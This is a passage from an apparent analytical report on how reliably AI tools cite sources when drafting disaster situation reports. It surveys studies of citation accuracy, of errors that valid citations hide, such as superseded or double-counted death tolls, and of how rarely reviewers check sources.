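The last three labels, which all mean that a claim lacks proper support, cover 11.0 per cent of claims. One of the incorrect claims described Artemis II as a crewed mission that orbits the Moon, but according to a cited page, it would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. A program that only matched words would probably have approved that claim.

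The five labels would suit situation reports better than a simple yes or no. A claim that the sources contradict needs correcting at once, while one they don't address may only need a better citation. The "ambiguous" label would also mark cases where a ministry and a newspaper give different death tolls, although someone would still have to check whether the two counts refer to the same day.

Xu and colleagues checked both steps of their Google audit against human judgments. In 100 summaries, the model had extracted 1,379 claims, of which only 24 were faulty, but it had missed 273 facts, about one in six. Those facts never reached the judge, so the 11 per cent figure does not cover them. If the extraction step skipped a figure in a situation report, that figure would also go unchecked, and the results would not show the omission. A simple precaution is to have software list every number and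 date in the draft and confirm that each appears in at least one extracted claim.

For the second step, two people reviewed 100 of the judge's verdicts, 20 for each label, and agreed with 98. The other two verdicts were too generous. Agreement may be high partly because facts about sports results and film awards are often easy to check. The reviewers also worked from the same matched sources as the judge, which would make it hard for them to notice evidence the judge had missed.

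The audit is also lenient because the judge saw every page cited anywhere in the summary, apart from social media posts, and passed a claim if any of them supported it. So the audit doesn't test whether each claim has the right link next to it. The ISI annotators did test that, which is one reason not to conclude from 89 per cent in one study and 76 per cent in the other that Google's links are better.

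### How far to trust an automated judge

A judge can agree with human annotators most of the time and still miss every unsupported claim. In the ISI sample, about 82 per cent of claims had at least partial support, so a judge that approved every claim would agree with the annotators about 82 per cent of the time without catching any errors.

For the generated answers, Decostanzi and colleagues compared the model judge with people only on relevance (whether an answer addressed its question). They report no such comparison for citations. So although they write that automated evaluation can be a credible proxy for expert review, their study provides no evidence that a model could have replaced the annotators in checking whether citations supported the claims.

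The evidence for the judge is weak even on relevance. The judge and the annotators agreed on 70.1 per cent of answers. The judge's F1 score is higher, at 81.0 per cent. F1 combines the share of relevant answers that the judge labelled relevant (97.1 per cent) with the share of its "relevant" labels that were right (69.5 per cent). Taken at face value, these figures imply that the judge labelled about nine in ten answers relevant and identified fewer than one in five of the irrelevant ones. Labelling every answer relevant would have given an F1 score of about 79 per cent.

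The same arithmetic implies that people found only about two-thirds of the answers relevant, whereas the main results give 86.3 per cent. The comparison may have used different answers, or two of the study's figures may be swapped, in which case the judge was too strict rather than too lenient. Either way, the 81 per cent is a weak reason to rely on the judge.

Model judges can also score other models' output, or their own, too highly. Nemkova and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave its own reports full marks on a questionnaire about relevance and completeness, while two UNDP experts gave them a little over 60 per cent.

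Hirsch and colleagues used a more careful method to trace errors through research agents. Their judge must first copy, word for word, the parts of the input that support a sentence. Software confirms that the copied text appears in the input. The judge then decides whether those extracts imply the sentence and whether the sentence has the right citations. A person who doubts a verdict can read the extracts instead of the whole document.

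The judge sorts failures into four kinds. A sentence may go beyond its input (a hallucination), rely on material that had no citation, omit its own citation, or cite only some of the sources it needs. These categories help whoever has to repair the tool, because a missing citation may call for different instructions, while a hallucination may call for a better model.

This judge matched human checkers in 76 per cent of cases in a test on 50 sentences. Its agreement score was 0.62, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two people working separately reached 0.71. The judge therefore did nearly as well as a second person, on a task where even people with experience of such systems disagree fairly often.

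An agency that wants to use a judge should test it on its own drafts. Two people could label a hundred or so claims without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample needs plenty of bad links, and a random sample might contain fewer than 20. The most informative results are the share of bad links the judge caught and the share of good links it flagged by mistake. The agency should repeat the test when the judge or the type of document changes, because a judge that does well on English news may do much worse on a scanned bulletin in Arabic.

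### News assistants and research agents

Situation reports draw heavily on news, so it matters how well AI assistants cite it. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) studied this with the BBC in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 public broadcasters rated 2,709 answers, which the broadcasters had collected in 14 languages in May and June 2025 from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

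Significant sourcing problems affected 31 per cent of the answers. The journalists counted cases where the source didn't support the claim, where the assistant gave no source, and where it made a false or unverifiable statement about its sources. Gemini had such problems in 72 per cent of its answers, ChatGPT in 24 per cent, and Copilot and Perplexity in 15 per cent each. Each broadcaster had asked the assistants to use its own sources where possible. This may have increased the number of problems, since an assistant that found nothing suitable might have credited the broadcaster anyway.

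One of the 30 standard questions was "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" Even excluding sourcing problems, 47 per cent of the answers to it had a significant issue, the second-worst result of all the questions. The earthquake had happened about two months earlier, so it was no longer breaking news. The Finnish broadcaster Yle observed that assistants often combine articles published at different times. An answer can therefore mix an early death toll with a later one, which is a dangerous mistake in a situation report.

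When the BBC compared its own results with those from about six months earlier, the share of answers with any significant issue had fallen from 51 to 37 per cent. The share of Copilot's answers with sourcing problems fell from 27 to 10 per cent, while Gemini's stayed at about 47 per cent on the BBC's questions.

A rate per answer can't be compared directly with a rate per citation. The ISI tool's answers had about nine citations each. If every citation had a 76 per cent chance of fully supporting its claim, and errors were independent, fewer than one answer in ten would have nine fully supporting citations. Sourcing problems in 31 per cent of answers may therefore be a better result than a lack of full support in 24 per cent of citations. This comparison is rough, because errors probably cluster in certain answers and the journalists counted only problems they thought significant.

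Research agents such as AI-Q are closer to what a situation report tool does. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) tested 14 models as research agents on 130 questions. It checked whether each citation's link worked, whether the page was about the right subject, and whether it supported the facts in the claim. An automated judge made the last two checks, after people had reviewed 50 to 100 of its verdicts and adjusted it.

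For the 11 commercial models, at least 94 per cent of links worked and at least 80 per cent of pages were on the right subject, but support for the facts ranged from 39 per cent for GPT-5 Mini to 77 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. The invented answer above has the same problem, because passage C was about homes in Belmora but contained nothing about 300 of them being destroyed. A reviewer who only checks that a link opens and its headline is relevant would miss many of these failures.

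This study's strict rules probably lower the scores. If a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to all the uncited sentences before it, whether or not it belongs to them. Each citation also has to support the claim on its own, so both citations for the total of 5,300 in Belmora and Tarsk could fail. A citation also fails if the judge is uncertain.

Other measurements vary widely. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that citation accuracy on a widely used set of 100 research tasks ranged from 78 per cent for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94 per cent for Claude with search. On another set, taken from real use of Perplexity in ten fields, the best system scored only 65 per cent for citation quality. Hirsch and colleagues measured recall for three open-source agents on 20 tasks and got 58.7 per cent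 for AI-Q, 28.5 per cent for MS-Agent and 7.1 per cent for TrajectoryKit.

TrajectoryKit, which ran on a much smaller model than the other two, repeatedly made up precise statistics and cited sources that didn't contain them. Its reports still scored about as well as MS-Agent's on general quality, so a reader might not have noticed the errors. Agencies that want to run a small model on their own computers to keep sensitive documents private should test its citations especially carefully.

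The table puts the main results side by side, with the rule behind each.

| Study | What it tested | Result | What counted as a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decostanzi and colleagues | A situation report tool | 76% of claims | Full support from the passages cited for the claim, as judged by people |
| Xu and colleagues | Google's AI summaries | 89% of claims | At least broad support somewhere in the pages cited for the whole summary |
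| EBU | Four news assistants | 69% of answers | No significant sourcing problem in the answer, as judged by journalists |
| Onweller and colleagues | 11 commercial models as research agents | 39–77% of citations | Support for the facts from one cited page alone |
| Hirsch and colleagues | Three open-source research agents | 7–59% of claims | Support from the sources cited for the claim, taken together |

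None of these tools cites well enough for someone to sign a report without checking it. The third column is not a sound basis for ranking them. The newest models in these studies date from the first half of 2026, and current ones may do better.

Newer versions sometimes do worse, however. In the tests by Onweller and colleagues, 54 per cent of Claude Opus 4.6's cited facts were supported, compared with 77 per cent for Opus 4.5. GPT-5.4 also did worse than GPT-5.2, with 48 per cent against 59, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better than Sonnet 4.5. An agency therefore can't assume that a result measured on one version applies to the next.

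More searching didn't help either. Onweller and colleagues varied the number of times a model could use its search tools, from 2 to 150. The share of facts supported by the cited sources fell from 79 to 17 per cent with GPT-5.4, and from 80 to 58 per cent with Claude Opus 4.6, although over 90 per cent of links still worked and led to relevant pages. GPT-5.4 had already dropped to 46 per cent at ten calls. Onweller and colleagues suspect that the models mix up facts when they have too many sources to combine. A tool that works from a fixed collection of documents may behave differently, but the finding is a good reason to measure citation support again before doubling the number of passages the model receives.

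## Errors that a correct citation does not reveal

A report could score 100 per cent on citation precision and recall and still mislead its readers, because both measures compare a claim only with the passages cited for it. Claims based on the propaganda and mislabelled documents in GANNET could pass that comparison because the fault lay in the stored source. Errors can also arise when every source is genuine and correctly labelled, because the tool may never have had the important facts, or may have had them and cited something else.

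### Drafts that match their sources but not the official record

Kumar compared 261 machine-written reports with 121 professional ones and showed how much a machine-written report can miss. The machine-written reports were based on Twitter posts about Cyclone Idai, hurricanes Irma and Maria, the 2017 earthquake in Puebla, Mexico, and the 2018 floods in Kerala, India. For each day with enough posts, two DeepSeek models generated situation reports from a sample of up to 400 posts. Each model was run once with general instructions and once with a list of the 15 types of information that professional reports usually contain.

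The drafts could look as good as the professional reports in the topics they covered. For Cyclone Idai, one AI judge gave the best set of drafts 0.827 out of 1 and the professional reports 0.821, a difference that could easily be chance. Three other judges scored the professional reports higher.

The figures were much worse. A program extracted the numbers from the drafts, from official reports of the same day and from all of that day's posts, then looked for exact matches. These are the results for the three main disasters:

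| Disaster | Draft figures found in the posts | Official figures found in the drafts | Official casualty figures found in the drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclone Idai | 85.4% | 11.0% | 33.0% |
| Hurricane Irma | 90.1% | 5.4% | 52.1% |
| Hurricane Maria | 85.8% | 8.9% | 12.5% |

Kumar didn't score citations, but the first column suggests that a reviewer who opened the right post for each figure would usually have found the number there. The draft would still have omitted about nine in ten official figures, and no citation would have pointed to them.

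Most of the missing figures weren't in the posts either. The program found matches in the posts for only 14 to 20 per cent of official figures, and Kumar's manual audit showed that most of those matches were coincidences. The program also missed real matches, though less often. Kumar checked 50 official figures that it had marked as absent from the posts and confirmed that 45 were. Correcting for both kinds of error suggests that the posts contained about one official figure in nine. The audit was small, so this estimate is rough, but it means a better model could not have recovered most of the official figures from those posts.

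Even the best sets of drafts scored 20 to 46 percentage points below the professional reports on stating their own date, issuing organisation, series and authority. A missing date has no citation, so a reviewer checking the citations won't find it. Software can easily catch the omission by blocking a report's release until someone has entered the issuing office and the cut-off date for its figures.

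Accurate copying can expose personal data. Kumar found that drafts could repeat phone numbers and email addresses from the posts. A citation would only show that the tool had copied them correctly, so drafts need a separate check for personal data.

The study has several limits. All the posts were in English and came from a labelled sample of about 77,000 out of some 24 million, so other tweets may have contained more official figures. Both models came from the same company. Kumar did all the human checking alone, after approving the list of 15 information types. The AI judges read only the first 20,000 characters of long professional reports. When Kumar had 12 of these judged in full, the reports' scores rose by 0.056 on average, about nine times the drafts' lead on Idai. For Puebla and Kerala, the drafts contained over a fifth of official figures, but each result comes from only eight pairs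 of reports.

### What carries over to tools that read articles

The low percentages probably don't carry over. News articles often repeat official figures, and a tool that reads ReliefWeb may have the official report itself among its sources. Articles also come with a publisher and a date, which give the tool more information for attributing a number.

A tool can't cite a document that isn't among its sources. An agency can measure the resulting omissions on a past emergency by listing the figures in the official reports, then counting how many appear in the tool's source documents and how many in its draft. If most are missing from the documents, the list of publishers needs improving. If they are in the documents but not in the draft, the problem is in retrieval or writing.

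News reports can also include casualties that official records lack. *Assessing On-the-Ground Disaster Impact Using Online Data Sources* (2025) compares news and social media with SHELDUS, a database of disaster losses in the United States. After Hurricane Irma, the press and social media reported deaths and injuries in Orange County, Florida, but the official records had none. SHELDUS figures are conservative and cover direct damage, while articles often include deaths whose link to the disaster is unclear. If a draft and the official record disagree, either could be right, and someone needs to find out what each figure includes.

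### One death toll in three articles

Suppose that the tool writing about the invented Belmora floods has three articles on the death toll, also invented:

- A newspaper, 12 March: "Floods have killed 15 people in Belmora district, nine of them in Belmora town, police said."
- A news website, 13 March: "At least 15 people have died in the Belmora floods, according to local media."
- A radio station's website, 14 March: "The district disaster office has confirmed 12 deaths in the floods. Three people whom police had counted as dead have turned up alive. The office has no information from three villages north of the river. The district hospital's count is 17, which includes five people who died of cholera after drinking flood water."

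The tool writes its report on 15 March. It could include any of the sentences below, each with a valid citation.

| Sentence in the report | Cited source | Why it misleads | Check that would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The disaster office has confirmed 12 deaths." | Radio station | It omits the three villages with no count | List the source sentences that the draft didn't use |
| "Police had counted 15 deaths in Belmora district by 12 March." | Newspaper | A later count has replaced it | Search for newer figures for the same place |
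| "At least 15 people have died in the Belmora floods." | Newspaper and news website | The two links probably lead to one police count | Find out who counted |
| "The district hospital has counted 17 deaths." | Radio station | It hides a lower count that uses a different definition | Show every death toll side by side |
| Under the heading "Belmora town": "Police had counted 15 deaths by 12 March." | Newspaper | The 15 deaths were in the whole district | Compare the heading with the place in the passage |

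An automated judge that saw only each sentence and its cited passage would probably approve all five.

### Facts that the draft leaves out

Reports with accurate citations often omit much of what they should contain. *Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track* (2025) covers a competition in which systems wrote reports, with citations, from foreign-language news. Assessors had listed the facts that each report should contain. In ten sets of reports based on Chinese documents, 80 to 93 per cent of citations supported their sentences, but the reports contained only 18 to 33 per cent of the listed facts. The set with the best citations, at 93 per cent, contained 18 per cent of the facts, so a buyer who compared only citations would have chosen one of the least complete systems. A short report has to leave things out, however, so the ideal share of listed facts may be well below 100 per cent.

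Listing the sources that a draft didn't cite would expose some omissions, but not the missing villages in Belmora, because the report does cite the article that contains that fact. The tool should therefore list unused sentences as well as unused documents. To keep the list short, it could start with sentences that contain a number or place absent from the draft, and sentences that describe a gap in a count.

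This list covers only what the tool has collected, so if no article mentions the three villages, the tool has nothing to display about them. A reviewer could compare the places in the draft with a map of the flooded area and ask about any that are missing. The reviewer could also check the draft against the latest official report, particularly for figures on subjects that journalists rarely cover.

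### Counts that a later one replaces

The death toll from the earthquake off Mindanao in the Philippines on 8 June 2026 went down as well as up. Terra Daily's *Rain, aftershocks hamper rescuers as Philippines puts quake toll at 46*, a story from the news agency AFP, appears alongside AFP's earlier headlines, which put the toll at at least 15, then 31, then 35 on the first day, 41 on the second and 46 on the third. On 11 June, Philstar's *53 bodies retrieved after Mindanao quake* (2026) reported a count that the fire bureau was still validating.

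The next morning the government's toll was 55, according to CNA's *Rain, aftershocks hamper rescuers as Philippine quake toll hits 55* (2026). That afternoon the government cut it to 46, citing "validation and verification of reports", and raised the number of missing by seven, to 38. Two weeks later the toll had reached 81, according to Daily Tribune's *Mindanao quake death toll climbs to 81* (2026).

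A situation report written at noon on 12 June could have correctly cited CNA for 55 deaths and been out of date by the evening. Taking the highest number would have kept 55 after the government withdrew it. Taking the newest number works better here, but it isn't reliable either. Srikanth and Petley (2026), in *Why counting disaster fatalities is harder than it looks*, imagine a toll that goes from 20 to 27 and then to 23. They call the latest number the "obvious answer" but argue that each count depends on what the counters treated as the event and which deaths they attributed to it. The newest article may also repeat an old count, as the news website does in the Belmora example.

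Before a report goes out, the tool should search its documents for newer counts of the same thing in the same place, sorting them by the date of the count rather than the date of the article. Including the date of the count in the sentence also makes an outdated figure less misleading. "The government's count was 55 on the morning of 12 June" stayed true after the government changed its total.

Date problems also appear in *Where did you get that?* (2025), a study of linking summaries to their sources for analysts. An annotator repeatedly noted that a shift in time had made the linked passages inconsistent with the summary.

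An agency could test how its tool handles revised figures before an emergency. *Detect, Remask, Repair* (2026) describes a test set of short news timelines, each with four or five updates. The early updates are plausible but incomplete, and later ones change the central fact. Language models wrote these timelines from real news articles, so the timelines may be tidier than real coverage. The agency could run a similar test with the articles on the Mindanao earthquake, giving them to the tool in order and checking whether it still reports 55 after the government's correction.

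### Many articles, one original

After the September 2023 floods in Derna, Libya, an OCHA situation report gave about 11,300 deaths in the city and credited the Libyan Red Crescent. International media repeated the number widely. The next day, an OCHA spokesperson called it an "unfortunate mistake" in The New Arab's *Libya floods* and said OCHA was replacing the report online. Akbarzai and Roth reported for CNN that the new version gave at least 3,958 deaths across Libya and credited WHO. The Red Crescent told CNN it had never released the higher figure.

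Many publishers reported 11,300 deaths that weekend, but their articles seem to trace back to one line in one report, and the organisation named as the source disowned the figure. A tool could have cited each article correctly. If it had treated them as separate evidence, its confidence in the figure would have risen with each copy.

The wrong attribution continued to appear after the correction. Good Morning America's *UN dramatically revises down death toll from Libya floods amid chaotic response*, with figures from the Monday evening, explains that the UN had switched to WHO's number. But it still says that the Red Crescent had reported 11,300 deaths, and it places them in eastern Libya instead of Derna alone. A tool could repeat both errors and still cite the article accurately.

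The withdrawal means that a report should not present 11,300 as a Red Crescent count. It doesn't prove that the real toll was lower, and The New Arab wrote that it could neither confirm nor rule out the higher number.

The tool can expose copies by recording who made each count and grouping the articles that rely on it. The inspection view could then display "two articles, one police count" beside the Belmora claim. When an article doesn't name the original source, such as a website that credits only "local media", the safe assumption is that it copied the figure until someone finds otherwise. Software can suggest likely copies by looking for the same number in similar wording, though two outlets may match because they attended the same press conference. For the most important figures, someone should contact the organisation credited with the count. In the Derna case, a call to the Red Crescent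 would probably have exposed the mistake.

### Counts that measure different things

When sources disagree on an important fact, such as a casualty figure, a simple instruction can help. A prompt in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) instructs the model to give both versions with brief attribution, instead of "silently adopting the most widely repeated one". This works only if the tool has retrieved both versions. Giving both also doesn't explain why they differ, which may be what readers most need to know.

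Hurricane Maria, another of Kumar's main cases, shows how large the difference can be. According to In Development's *Disaster Data’s Shaky Foundations Undermine Relief*, Puerto Rico's government first reported 64 deaths, then 2,975 a year later. The low figure covered people the hurricane killed directly. The high one came from a study the government had commissioned, and included people who died over the following weeks and months, when power cuts shut hospitals and medical supplies ran out.

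The two figures also come from different methods. A commentary from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine distinguishes between documenting deaths, counting them and estimating them. The 2,975 is an estimate, so there is no list with that many names. A report could cite an official source for either number, but readers need the words "killed directly" or "estimated" to understand the number.

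Comparing drafts with official figures would not have solved this problem, because a draft that copied every official toll in the weeks after Maria would have done well in Kumar's comparison and still missed most of the deaths. Political pressure or a damaged administration can also leave official tolls incomplete. A week after twin earthquakes in Venezuela, the authorities had counted at least 2,295 dead. Saltman, Soares and colleagues (2026), in *As Venezuelan morgues fill and the death toll slowly rises, questions remain*, write that both Venezuelans and outside observers found the number remarkably low. Checking a draft against an official report can reveal figures that the tool missed or miscopied, but a toll that matches the report may still be incomplete.

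A side-by-side display of conflicting figures should include the definition and method behind each one. In Belmora, this would show that the hospital's count of 17 deaths includes five from cholera, which explains the difference from the disaster office's count of 12. The report could then give both numbers in one sentence and explain why they differ.

### A true figure in the wrong place

In July 2026, floods after Typhoon Maysak killed 39 people in the Chinese region of Guangxi and left nine missing. According to Global Times' *Guangxi death toll from Typhoon Maysak rises to 39* (2026), 26 of the deaths resulted from the breach of one reservoir in the city of Nanning. The sentence "The floods killed 39 people" would therefore be correct in a section on Guangxi but wrong in one on Nanning. An editor could create this error just by moving the sentence under another heading, and the citation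 would still link to the right article.

Adding figures can be just as risky. Someone might combine the 39 dead and nine missing into "48 people dead or missing" and cite each part correctly. But five of the bodies from the reservoir breach had not been identified, and officials warned that some people might be in both totals.

The figure may even belong to another disaster. Notes in *Where did you get that?* record one linked passage about a different fire and some summaries with too little detail to identify the event. A sentence that names neither the place nor the date can match passages about several disasters. Location labels can also be wrong, and *Assessing On-the-Ground Disaster Impact Using Online Data Sources* found that these errors occasionally misled the models it tested.

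One remedy is for software to complete each sentence before it is checked, adding the place, population and date from the headings. The judge can then compare "In Belmora town, police had counted 15 deaths by 12 March" with the newspaper's figure of nine deaths for the town. The same step would catch a count of registered refugees in a section on everyone who had fled. Arithmetic helps too, since a town's death toll can't exceed its district's if both counts use the same date and definition.

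### Asking a model whether a figure is plausible

A model can also compare a claim with an independent estimate of what probably happened. Douglas, Delos Reyes and Kitamoto (2026), in *LLM-based uncertainty assessment of social media situational signals for crisis reporting*, tried this with Twitter posts about six earthquakes. They took their estimates from PAGER, an automatic US Geological Survey system that estimates the strength of an earthquake's shaking, the number of people exposed to it, and the likely deaths and economic losses.

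A small open model, Gemma 2, read each post with the estimates for its location, then rated the post's plausibility from 1 to 5 and its own confidence in that rating from 0 to 100. The researchers averaged the scores from three runs with different amounts of randomness. They then divided the posts into four groups by high or low plausibility and high or low confidence, and had the model write a separate report for each group. A plausible post with low confidence, such as an early report of bridge damage, would be a good candidate for checking.

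The evaluation did not test whether the ratings were right. It measured how much they varied, using entropy:

> entropy = −(sum of p × log₂ p over the five ratings)

Here p is the share of posts with a given rating. Entropy is 0 if all posts get the same rating and about 2.32 if they are spread evenly over all five ratings. The six earthquakes scored between 0.89 and 1.82. The baseline scored 0 because it treated all posts as equally plausible, so even random ratings would have beaten it. Many of the confidence scores were 100, which Douglas and colleagues attribute to language models' known tendency to be overconfident.

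A true report can also look implausible. When an earthquake hit Myanmar in March 2025, a high-rise collapsed in distant Bangkok, which had little other structural damage. Douglas and colleagues use this example to warn that regional estimates can miss isolated events. They also state that their system is not a fact-checking tool, so a low rating is a reason to check a post rather than delete it.

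Rating the plausibility of figures would help little with the errors in this section. Death tolls of 12, 15 and 17 are all plausible for a serious flood, as 46 and 55 were for the Mindanao earthquake. The estimates in the experiment were also fixed for each earthquake, so they could not show that a newer count had replaced an older one. A plausibility rating is more likely to catch a large mistake, such as a typing error that turns 15 deaths into 1,500.

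### How the LT4CPR shared task scores reports

Researchers often compare tools in shared tasks, competitions in which every team's system works from the same data. In LT4CPR's *Shared Task on Situation Report Generation* (2026), teams turn crisis-related social media posts into a structured situation report. LT4CPR is a workshop on language technology for crises, first held in November 2026.

According to Kumar, the guidelines compare sections 3 to 11 of each report with a reference report on text similarity, bullet-point alignment, and agreement on confidence labels. Scores are averaged within each time window, then across the windows of a crisis, then across crises. But the official ranking uses only text similarity, calculated as the mean of BERTScore and BLEURT. Bullet alignment appears only in a secondary file, and the official software doesn't compute agreement on the confidence labels.

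BERTScore represents each word as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. For every word in the draft it finds the most similar word in the reference, and averages these similarities to get precision (P). Doing the same from the reference to the draft gives recall (R). The two combine into one score:

> BERTScore F1 = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R)

BLEURT is a model trained to predict how people would rate the similarity of two texts.

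Suppose the reference reads "By 14 March, floods had killed 12 people in Belmora district" and the draft is identical except that it gives 15 deaths. Ten of the 11 words are the same. If each of these scored 1, and "12" and "15" had a similarity of 0.8, precision and recall would both be 10.8 divided by 11, for a score of 0.98. "The disaster office has confirmed a dozen deaths" has the right number but would probably score lower, because so few of its words match.

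Text similarity scores barely drop when a figure is superseded or for the wrong area, and they do not show when several posts repeat one original. An omission can lower recall, but a missing sentence about three villages has little effect on the average for a long report. If the reference text contains only one of two conflicting counts, a draft that explains both may lose points for the extra words.

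In Kumar's tests, drafts that covered more of the 15 information types tended to get lower BERTScores. The correlation was between −0.43 and −0.47 for the three main disasters, on a scale from −1 to 1. Length explains part of this, because more complete drafts were longer, but for Idai the correlation was still about −0.25 after allowing for length. ROUGE-L, an older measure based on the longest sequence of words two texts share, had no clear relationship with completeness. Kumar didn't test BLEURT or use the shared task's own reference reports, so the official ranking may be better than these results suggest.

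Kumar recommends calculating precision and recall separately for figures, with another result for casualties alone. The organisers should also score professional reports under the same rules, to show what a good result looks like, and publish how much of the reference information was in the posts.

CrisisFACTS, an earlier challenge that Buntain and others piloted in 2022, scored summaries fact by fact. It used several streams of data about each disaster and measured how much a summary repeated itself. Scoring by facts can distinguish a report of 12 deaths from one of 15 if the people who write the reference list have chosen the right count.

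## Whether people open the sources and catch errors

A citation helps readers catch an error only if they open the source and compare it with the report. In studies of AI search and chatbots, most people opened few of the sources, and many who did open them still missed errors. No published trial seems to have measured how often readers of situation reports check sources and catch errors, so the evidence below comes from other kinds of text.

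### Four steps from a citation to a caught error

To catch a change from "4,200 people" in the Belmora bulletin to "4,200 families" in the report, a reviewer has to open the source, read the right passage, see that the two texts differ, and then correct the sentence before the report goes out. The chance of catching the error is the product of the four rates:

> catch rate = opens the source × reads the right passage × sees the mismatch × acts on it

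Each rate applies only to the errors that remain after the previous step. The table follows 100 errors through the steps. All its rates are assumptions, chosen to show the arithmetic.

| Step | Assumed rate | Errors still on course to be caught |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the source | 30% | 30 |
| Reads the right passage | 80% | 24 |
| Sees the mismatch | 60% | 14 |
| Acts on it | 90% | 13 |

At these rates, the reviewer misses 87 of the 100 errors, though no single rate looks disastrous. Opening every source, with nothing else changed, would raise the catch rate from 13 to 43 per cent. A reviewer who still opened only 30 per cent of the sources could catch no more than 30 per cent of the errors, even with no mistakes after opening them.

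The last step is easy to forget. A reviewer who sees "people" in the bulletin may assume that the tool took "families" from another source, or may notice the difference just before the deadline and leave it uncorrected.

### How often people open a source

The Pew Research Center, a US research organisation, analysed the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025, including what they did after seeing one of Google's AI summaries (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*). Nobody had asked the participants to check anything.

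*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of AI answers that the Washington Post ran on its own website in October and November 2024. Of the readers who searched the site, 10,922 got an AI answer citing up to five articles, above the usual results, and 26,639 got only the usual results.

Two other experiments used paid online participants. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate how much they trusted the answers, which came with zero, one or five citations. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer hard factual questions with help from an AI that was wrong half the time. For half of the questions, the AI's answer came with three links.

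| Study | What counted as opening a source | How often it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | Clicking a source cited in Google's AI summary | 1% of visits to pages with a summary |
| Lee and colleagues | Opening an article that the AI answer cited | About 14% of searches |
| Ding and colleagues | Holding the mouse over a citation to see its web address | 10% of answers with citations |
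| Kim and colleagues | Clicking at least one of the links | 26% of answers with links |

The 1 per cent may be slightly too low. Pew counted only the first three sources in each summary and collected the summaries in April, so some may have changed since the searches in March. The Post's 14 per cent is probably too high as a measure of checking, because its readers came to a news site to read articles and may have clicked just to learn more. Clicks on ordinary results also fell by 21 percentage points, so fewer searches led to an article. The 10 per cent in the study by Ding and colleagues is also too high, since a web address doesn't show whether the page supports the answer.

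People vary widely in how often they open sources. Of the 308 participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 never clicked a link, while 45 clicked in all four of the tasks that had links. An agency that tests an inspection view on three colleagues could easily pick three people who behave the same way.

When the AI gave a short answer with links, participants clicked on them 28 per cent of the time, whether the answer was right or wrong. They seem to have had little sense of which answers needed checking.

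People may open sources more often when they are being watched. Before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues observed 16 people thinking aloud as they used ChatGPT, and they clicked on sources at a rate of 64 per cent. The tasks differed in other ways, so the researcher's presence may not explain the whole gap between this rate and the one in the main experiment. But if staff check sources diligently during a demonstration in front of the developers, that is weak evidence of what they will do alone.

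People may not read sources even when their task depends on them. In He and Liu's essay-writing experiment, participants saw about 26 citations each and had to cite at least four sources. They mostly skimmed the previews and opened the full text less than once per round of conversation. In sessions that typically lasted 23 minutes, the average time they spent reading sources ranged from 23 to 69 seconds, depending on the layout. They read longest with the layout that hid the source list until they opened it.

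### What people notice once the source is open

People who open a source often still miss the AI's error. When the AI in the experiment by Kim and colleagues was wrong, people who clicked a link gave the right answer 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for people who had links but didn't click. The links led to real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate.

Participants chose whether to click, so the 13-point gap may partly reflect differences between those who clicked and those who didn't. The questions were also unusually hard, because the researchers had picked ones that fewer than half of people get right. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of tools that link only to a document. Participants had to find the relevant fact on a whole web page, and many apparently missed it, misread it or kept the AI's answer anyway.

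Taking people straight to the right words seems to work much better. In the medical records experiment by Kambhamettu and colleagues, participants gave 28 correct answers out of 40 to questions about GPT-4's errors when they had links between phrases, and 5 out of 40 without them. Only 20 people took part.

Studies with planted errors give a better idea of how many errors people miss, because the researchers know what there was to find. In *GenAudit* (2024), participants had limited time to find as many errors as they could in AI summaries of news articles, which they were given alongside the summaries. A model had inserted extra errors into the summaries. Participants found 62.2 per cent of the errors unaided and 79.4 per cent with a tool that marks the evidence for each claim and suggests corrections.

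The 62.2 per cent is useful for planning because it was measured under such favourable conditions. Participants had the article and knew they were looking for errors, yet they missed more than a third. Someone reviewing a situation report may have dozens of documents and no reason to suspect a given sentence.

*Verifying Text Summaries of Relational Data Sets* (2018) is about numbers, which matter most in a situation report. People checked numerical claims in articles from outlets such as the New York Times against the databases behind them. They had 5 minutes for a short article and 20 for a long one. Those who wrote their own database queries found 30 per cent of the wrong claims. Those who used a tool called AggChecker, which let them select the right query for each claim, found all of them.

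The tool's users also raised fewer false alarms, as 91 per cent of the claims they marked as wrong were wrong, compared with 57 per cent for people writing their own queries. The evidence was the same in both cases, so the difference came from how easily people could reach and use it. But a figure is easier to look up in a database than in a bulletin, because the bulletin may not make clear who or what was counted.

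### Sources that correct and sources that reassure

Sources can reduce misplaced trust in an AI's answer. Kim and colleagues tested this by varying whether the answer came with links, a paragraph of explanation, both or neither. The table gives the share of people who reached the right answer.

| What came with the AI's answer | When the AI was wrong | When the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 21.8% | 67.2% |
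| Explanation only | 17.2% | 78.2% |
| Links only | 31.8% | 73.4% |
| Both | 23.1% | 79.9% |

The links helped people whether the AI was right or wrong. The explanation helped when the AI was right but did harm when it was wrong, because it made people more likely to accept the answer either way. A situation report resembles the answers in the last row, since it surrounds its figures with fluent, detailed prose. In that row, the links did little more than offset the explanation's harm.

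People were more careful when the AI's explanation contained a contradiction. In one explanation, the AI wrote that more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then gave population figures that work out at about half. When the AI was wrong, 30.3 per cent of people reached the right answer if its explanation contained a contradiction, compared with 16.7 per cent if it was consistent. A tool that hides every disagreement between its sources would remove one of the clues that readers use.

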